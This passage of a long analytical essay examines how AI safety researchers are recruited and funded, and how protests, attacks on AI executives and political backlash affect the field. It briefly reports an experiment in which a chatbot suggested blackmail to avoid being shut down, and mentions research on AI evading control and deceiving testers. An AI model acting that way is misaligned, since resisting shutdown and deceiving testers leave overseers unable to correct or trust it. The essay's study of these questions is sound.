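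Respondents named personal contact most often. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Only 11% named Yudkowsky's writing and 4% Bostrom's. MATS and an online introductory course on AI safety got 2% each, but both programmes were new and small in 2022. According to the capacity-building essay, many respondents were recruited through organisations that run such groups and programmes. Respondents also knew that a funder of those organisations was conducting the survey, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Both biases would make groups and events look more important than they were.

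Books probably matter more than these percentages suggest, because students often encounter them through other people. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the essay's author that someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received a copy of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard, and then joined a weekly discussion in a dining hall. If he had answered the survey, he could have named the book, the discussion or both. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on a small set of interviews, in which three people named *Superintelligence* as particularly influential and three named 80,000 Hours.

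The same stories show that reading about AI risk can take years to change someone's career. Hobbhahn began safety research in 2022, seven years after receiving Bostrom's book, once a grant had made the move feel financially responsible. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read fiction by Yudkowsky at 14 but still expected to go into finance until an adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced him to people who did safety research for a living. The people in the essay were chosen because they had succeeded, so it leaves out readers who put the book down and forgot about it.

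News of progress in AI is the hardest influence to measure. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but would not arrive in his lifetime. He changed his mind at university, where he joined a reading group while language models were rapidly improving. Someone like him may credit the friends who persuaded him without recalling that the news had made their arguments believable.

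Videos are too recent to appear in the survey. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI danger, told the Inquirer that one had 10 million views, but nobody appears to have counted how many viewers became researchers. The essay's author thinks that a few very popular works do most of the good and that most people who make such content will reach a small audience. The author considers ordinary workshops and courses a safer choice, partly because newcomers meet professionals there.

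### Applications to MATS and BlueDot

Interest in training has grown since the letters. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) lists completed applications from its sixth cohort, in summer 2024, onward. They fell from 1,184 for that cohort to 878 for the next, rose to 1,454, fell to 1,296, and then rose to 2,210 for the tenth cohort, in summer 2026.

That is a rise of 87% in two years, or about 37% a year. If campaigning repelled technically able people, applications should have grown more slowly than AI as a whole. They seem to have kept pace. One reader of the field-size analysis cited an estimate that the number of machine learning papers published each year doubles about every two years. The comparison gives no sign that campaigning has driven applicants away, and no strong sign that it has attracted them.

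Other figures suggest faster growth. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025) reported that applications to MATS, which Kidd directs, were rising by 70% a year. He may have measured from an earlier date or included unfinished applications. MATS also replaced separate reviews by individual mentors with a central one for its tenth cohort, which could have encouraged more people to apply.

MATS's data cannot show whether publicity has brought in less qualified applicants. The education levels it lists cover only 75% of applicants to the tenth cohort, compared with nearly all applicants to earlier ones. The recorded fall in the share of applicants with doctorates, from 28% to 8%, could therefore be due to missing data.

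Publicity may have a stronger effect on introductory courses, since they require less commitment. Kidd passed on a report that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, were multiplying by 4.7 each year. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that the organization has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, at most about a tenth of its students have gone on to such work so far, and some of those work in policy.

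A shortage of mentors and places limits the number of new researchers more than a shortage of applicants does. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its first full programme, and its *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In 2026, MATS could still take only about one in eighteen people who completed an application. If a bestselling book had doubled the number of applicants, MATS would still have trained 120 people. They might have been better researchers, but its staff would have had twice as many applications to read.

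Some people in the field have worried about having too many recruits. MATS responded in May 2023 with *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*. It accepted that rapid growth was a risk and that a small number of people working carefully might do better if advanced AI was far off, but it thought the case for growth had become stronger because advanced AI seemed closer.

A reader of the capacity-building essay drew the opposite conclusion in 2026, guessing that half of the people who began serious work on AI safety in the following year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems. The essay's author replied that newcomers often do useful work in under a year. If the reader was right, campaigns that inspire schoolchildren to become alignment researchers may come too late.

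### Researchers who join AI companies

The best-known drawback of publicity is that it can recruit people to build the technology. *Superintelligence* may have done this by helping to motivate the founding of OpenAI. The founders had other motives, and someone else might have started a similar company, so nobody can say how much the book sped up AI progress. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR quoted in Transformer, compared the situation to one in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

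The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that several important researchers had left MIRI, FHI and similar groups for Google DeepMind and OpenAI by early 2017. A researcher could cost about ten times as much at OpenAI as at a poorly funded nonprofit, so the field's spending rose even if its output did not. The Centre also acknowledged that a researcher might be far more valuable inside a company. Someone who tests the newest models there may do more for safety than they could outside, but may also help the company sell those models.

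Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest funders of safety research, were also early investors in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy included AI company employees in its survey of what influenced people's careers. In such data, a student who joins an AI company's safety team after reading a book on extinction looks like a successful recruit, whatever the student later works on.

### Researchers who leave for communication

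Jeffrey Ladish, by contrast, moved from research toward public communication. He left a security job at Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. A couple of years later he decided that the field had plenty of such research but too few people who could explain it. He has since appeared in a popular video with Bernie Sanders and in a documentary whose trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

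His move took some of a researcher's time away from the field, but it could also increase the influence of everyone else's results. At an event in Berkeley, Ladish advised video makers to look for ideas in research papers, but they may choose the most frightening detail. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, then succeeded after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he took from a detail deep in the paper.

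The field can recruit presenters from outside research, which costs money but doesn't take researchers away from their work. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that ended with an event in Berkeley, recruited about a dozen people who already made videos on subjects such as romance novels and climate change. It required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Aric Floyd, who presents a video series on AI for 80,000 Hours, had acted in film and television.

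Some funders want researchers to change jobs, though mostly to recruit and train others rather than to campaign. The capacity-building essay argues that many new hires at Redwood Research, Apollo and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding or joining training organisations. On this argument, someone who persuades one equally talented friend to enter the field for life has almost doubled their contribution. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that such work was underrated, but would prefer active researchers to do more of it alongside their research. Nobody has published a count of how many researchers have given up research to campaign or recruit.

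### PauseAI's budget and the researchers'

PauseAI is too small to have taken much money from research. Da Rui and Fournes put its total spending at under $600,000 over three years, excluding the separate PauseAI US. The funding overview assumes that one employee costs OpenAI or Anthropic about $600,000 a year, including office space and computing. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave away that amount roughly every 13 hours. In mid-2026 PauseAI expected its money to run out that October.

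Other campaigning costs more. According to its website, the Future of Life Institute offers $100,000 a month for media projects about AI safety, so in six months that programme could spend as much as PauseAI had in three years. But the sum is still small beside the $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered in a single call for technical proposals, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

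Campaigners and researchers may compete more for funders' staff time than for their money, because the same people assess both groups' proposals. Coefficient Giving's 11-person capacity-building team makes up a third of the foundation's AI grant staff, which implies about 33 people in all. For the foundation to give away $1 billion in 2026, each would have to handle an average of about $30 million. It has already closed one call for proposals because it didn't have enough staff to run the call alongside other work.

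No large funder appears to have said publicly that it gave or withheld research money because of a protest, a book or an open letter. Some civil rights donors gave money to strengthen moderates against radicals, but no such motive is documented here. Berger and Oehlsen come closest to crediting a campaign. They list growing agreement about the worst risks among the changes since their foundation began this work in 2015, citing the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called the danger a global priority comparable to nuclear war. That is close to the wording of the May 2023 statement, so the campaign may have helped by getting important people to state their views. But Berger and Oehlsen also cite faster progress and new experiments in which models misbehaved, and their foundation had already been funding safety research for eight years before the statement.

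Coefficient Giving does not object to publicity in itself. Berger and Oehlsen include broad public awareness of AI's risks among the work they value. They also want AI safety to keep the support of both American parties, which gives them a reason to avoid campaigners who side with one. The capacity-building essay expresses hope for more books and videos for new audiences, but acknowledges that these can misrepresent important ideas or alienate people who would otherwise be sympathetic.

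Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) asks other donors to support areas that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. Any campaign group working in those areas would have to look to smaller funds, where it would compete more directly with researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund's median grant for AI safety is $25,000, often for one person's training or independent research. PauseAI's average annual spending would pay for about eight such grants.

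## Protest incidents and political attacks on safety researchers

Grant totals change for so many reasons that considerable damage to researchers' reputations could go unnoticed in them. Damage should be easier to trace after a sudden, well-publicised incident. If people blame researchers for what campaigners do, one would expect critics to publicly connect the two after a threat or an arrest, and a research organisation to then lose money, staff or access. Critics made the connection several times in 2025 and 2026, but the clearest loss was one communications job.

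### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices. WIRED reported that an internal message accused a man from Stop AI of wanting to hurt employees. Someone had called the police shortly before 11 a.m. to say the man was making threats nearby, and a police radio recording suggested he might have bought weapons. A senior member of OpenAI's security team later said there was no sign of an active threat.

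Stop AI identified the man as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. It said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and alerted the police and the AI companies. It said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he owned a weapon. Transformer's guide to the protest groups says the victim had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, but Stop AI's statement naming him mentions only a fear that he might get one.

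Kirchner missed a court hearing that same Friday, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The hearing was part of the case against Stop AI members for blocking OpenAI's doors, so the warrant does not confirm the allegation that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported the following April that he was still missing. The alleged threat, the most serious allegation against him, was reported by people who called the police, and no court had tested it.

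Other campaigners immediately condemned violence. PauseAI US said it was completely separate from Stop AI and its volunteers had to sign an agreement to obey the law. It turns away protest signs that show blood, and at each protest a volunteer checks that nobody is blocking the pavement. It also acknowledged organising a lawful protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before he helped found Stop AI.

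In Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has long criticised warnings of AI doom, connected Kirchner to a wider group of people. She argued that if extinction is imminent, almost any action can look like a small sacrifice, and she singled out Yudkowsky for setting the tone. She had evidence that some activists already thought this way, since Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, had written in September 2024 that if the world took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AI developers would be shot.

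Weiss-Blatt distinguished between groups that worry about AI. She noted that Stop AI was a small volunteer group without the billionaire funding behind much of the field, and she told readers not to confuse it with PauseAI or ControlAI. She criticised a way of talking about extinction and did not blame the people who test models. Stop AI was also at odds with the people she did blame. It had criticised Yudkowsky on social media and insulted the Center for AI Safety, and in April 2025 a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio.

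### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Goldman reports that the 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public chat server, including one that said it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. The suspect had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When members told him it would, he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

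Weiss-Blatt again blamed apocalyptic rhetoric, which she said could radicalise anxious young people even if it didn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US complained that critics were smearing her group. She expected the public to tell the groups apart more easily as it learned more about AI.

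The suspect can be linked to safety researchers only through a chat server anyone could join, then PauseAI, and then PauseAI's donors. The donor link is real, since Goldman identifies the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder, and the institute also paid for many early technical projects. But neither Weiss-Blatt nor Lubrano extended the argument to safety researchers.

In 2025, before either of these incidents, the Center for AI Safety, which does both research and advocacy, hired the podcast host John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks. Sherman was not a researcher, and he lost the job over his own words. The case is better evidence that research organisations fear being associated with talk of violence than that outsiders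 punish them for it.

### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic

The hunger strikes show how people react to protest that is extreme but peaceful. On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair near the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters, with a chalkboard message telling the company to stop the race to general intelligence (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that he was taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, and Techdirt says he kept this up for 30 days. In London, Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind for a week. He told Transformer that companies could easily ignore a one-day protest and that he wanted to be "actually annoying".

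Some of the sharpest criticism came from people already worried about AI. In a discussion among effective altruists, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, one commenter thought the fast was closer to delusional self-harm than legitimate protest. The commenter argued that it could not force Anthropic to do anything and would reach only people who already agreed, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue. That forecast proved wrong within about a year, because of a resignation rather than a fast.

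Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside the same building on 23 November 2026. He wanted Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI, stop training models altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He listed eight conditions and would end the strike if the company met any one of them (TechSpot (2026), in *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). One of his demands was a warning that AI might kill everyone. Callender said that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and that OpenAI could be next (Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). He was on his tenth day on 2 December, when Pho reported on the strike.

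Callender, who was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's building, wanted a warning that one of the company's senior researchers had already given. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had written publicly, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" A passer-by who knew this could reasonably see the two men as allies, even though Callender wanted Anthropic to stop building AI.

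The two groups also mix at protests. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares started trading and four days before Callender began, police arrested demonstrators at the company's headquarters (Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, described the protesters for local television as AI researchers and community members. Viewers of that report had little reason to see researchers and protesters as separate groups.

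The known harms from these protests fell on the protesters. Police arrested protesters in November, and in August Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI became the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). No donor or official has publicly said that a hunger strike turned them against alignment researchers.

### A resignation and the reaction to it

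The strongest attack on safety organisations came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and the British prime minister told Parliament that AI posed risks to national security. Within days, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

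Sceptics replied almost as quickly. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer examined the first minutes after Coxon posted and found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread his words. Thayer argued that they depended on the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies, and pointed to Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments in Anthropic. He also found it suspicious that Coxon spoke out so close to the launch of the Sanders bill to ban superintelligence. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, agreed and called the affair a "psy op".

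In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was leading the criticism. The article appeared in Model Republic on 25 September, by which time Coxon's posts had 173 million views. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary, and criticising METR, which tests AI models.

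Every line of attack spiked after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps pay for it. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post demanding "Americanism, not effective altruism", and around the same time President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Some busy critics had no known link to the industry, including a few on the left who thought the warnings were industry hype.

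Model Republic takes part in this dispute, and Johnston argues openly for one side. He concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to get their message about AI risk to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he claims that the accusation of running a paid campaign applies equally to the accusers.

The posts show that people with a financial or political interest amplified the criticism, but they are weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting these arguments, so the collection cannot show how large a part they played in the discussion. A sudden spike would also occur if many people who disliked AI regulation read the same news on the same day. Thayer's case against Coxon has the same weakness, since people who fear extinction from AI would naturally share such a post within minutes. In either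 case, messages between the groups or payments for particular posts would be much better evidence of coordination.

METR is a technical organisation, so blame did reach researchers. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published around the same time, probably prompted the attacks, and he does not mention protesters as a cause. His count measures how often people attacked METR, but not whether it lost a contract, a donor or a member of staff as a result.

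### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Much of the September criticism assumed that AI companies gain from frightening people. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this idea:

- **Marketing.** A product that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to run a business, so the warning works as an advertisement.
- **Distraction.** Newspaper space given to extinction is not available for plagiarism or water use.
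- **Regulatory capture.** If AI is dangerous, governments may trust only a few large companies with it and shut everyone else out.

The charge of regulatory capture has the clearest mechanism. If a new law required safety tests that cost $50 million for each model, a company with billions in revenue could pay for them, but a start-up probably couldn't. The law would then protect the large company from competition even if the tests were useful. If the public accepts any of these charges, a safety team's report that a model deceived its testers will look like marketing for the company.

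Alexander thinks all three are clearly false. Besides the surveys of academics and Amodei's early statements, he points to people who risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Alexander also argues that such warnings would be incredibly stupid as a corporate plot. The Sanders bill supports this argument, because a company seeking mild rules to keep out rivals would hardly want a law that could send its own staff to prison.

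He is convincing about sincerity, since Coxon told the public that his former employers were behaving irresponsibly, which would be an unlikely way to advertise them. The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI delayed its public share sale in September, when the alarm was at its height, but Anthropic went ahead with its own in November.

Sincerity is a weaker defence against the charge of regulatory capture, because people can honestly believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that benefits them. Alexander reports that in 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Such a coalition might prevent a reckless race, but it might also let its members control the market. The adviser said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how it would help the company win.

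Brockman's later conduct counts against the idea of a joint plot. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future. If OpenAI's leaders had agreed to seek regulation by frightening the public, its president would have been paying to defeat his own company's plan.

Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and war. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer said that nobody can really trust what "these self-interested billionaires" say, but that the technology they are building is dangerous. Greer wants Congress to listen to independent experts, researchers and the communities most affected, and to write rules that do not entrench the largest companies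 or undermine open-source models.

This position needs evidence from outside the companies, since people who distrust everything an executive says can't rely on the executive's warning either. Independent safety researchers could supply that evidence, so they might gain credibility as the companies lose it. Researchers employed by Anthropic or OpenAI would be worse off, however careful their experiments. Even independent researchers would face Thayer's objection about shared donors.

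### Whether opponents needed the protests

Opponents of AI regulation had strong reasons to attack safety groups even without protests. Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in August 2025, before the hunger strikes and the lockdown. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demand for unrestricted use of its AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes a fight over military contracts in which workers at other technology companies sided with Anthropic. That dispute, which protesters did not cause, prompted the defence secretary to attack effective altruism.

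The September attacks focused mainly on funding and party politics. Thayer wrote about shared donors and Democratic politicians, and Johnston traces the "doomer cult" and "woke left" arguments to well before Coxon's resignation. Critics could have made nearly all the same accusations if Stop AI had never existed. Leicht predicted that opponents would use shared funders to blame the whole field, and they did, although he expected protesters' mistakes to prompt the attacks.

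Protests may still have made the attacks more effective. Johnston says that critics were trying to equate support for regulation with extremism, and people who remembered the firebombing would find that easier to believe. PauseAI had also been marching since 2023, so there was no recent period without protest for comparison. Researchers could look for an effect by counting how many of Johnston's 10,000 posts mention protesters or violence and checking whether people shared those posts more widely than the rest.

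The claim that opponents would have reacted so strongly without any public advocacy is harder to defend. Coxon was trying to change what the public thought about AI, and the attacks surged when he succeeded. Researchers who want to avoid such attacks would therefore gain little by staying away from marches if their colleagues keep warning the public in other ways. They would have to ask those colleagues to stay silent about a danger that many of them believe is real.

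### Public concern as protection

Public concern can also weaken those who attack safety groups. Yildirim reports that Brockman withdrew his remaining support from Leading the Future after intense criticism. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the fund reported in October 2026 that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while political funds that support AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Hashim and Irwin attribute the fund's trouble partly to voters' support for AI regulation. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, but the donation figures come from official filings.

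The federal government also began to ask for technical advice. Hashim and Irwin report that a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October and commissioned a study of AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and of whether people can keep control of models. It also asked for a system for reporting incidents. Only weeks earlier, the president had called such fears a hoax. Public alarm may have changed the government's approach, but warnings from AI companies or advice from security officials could also have done so.

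None of this shows that voters have protected a research budget. The most relevant institutions exist mainly because of people who worked quietly with officials. Transformer counts Britain's AI Security Institute, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act among their successes. The British institute hired leading technical staff from AI companies and inspired similar bodies in other countries. But President Trump cancelled Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

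PauseAI's leaders would say that those measures were easy to undo because no organised group of voters was defending them. They may be right, but new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, even popular ones. A better test would be a government that tried to cut a safety institute's funding and backed down after voters objected. Campaigners could then point to research funding they had helped save.
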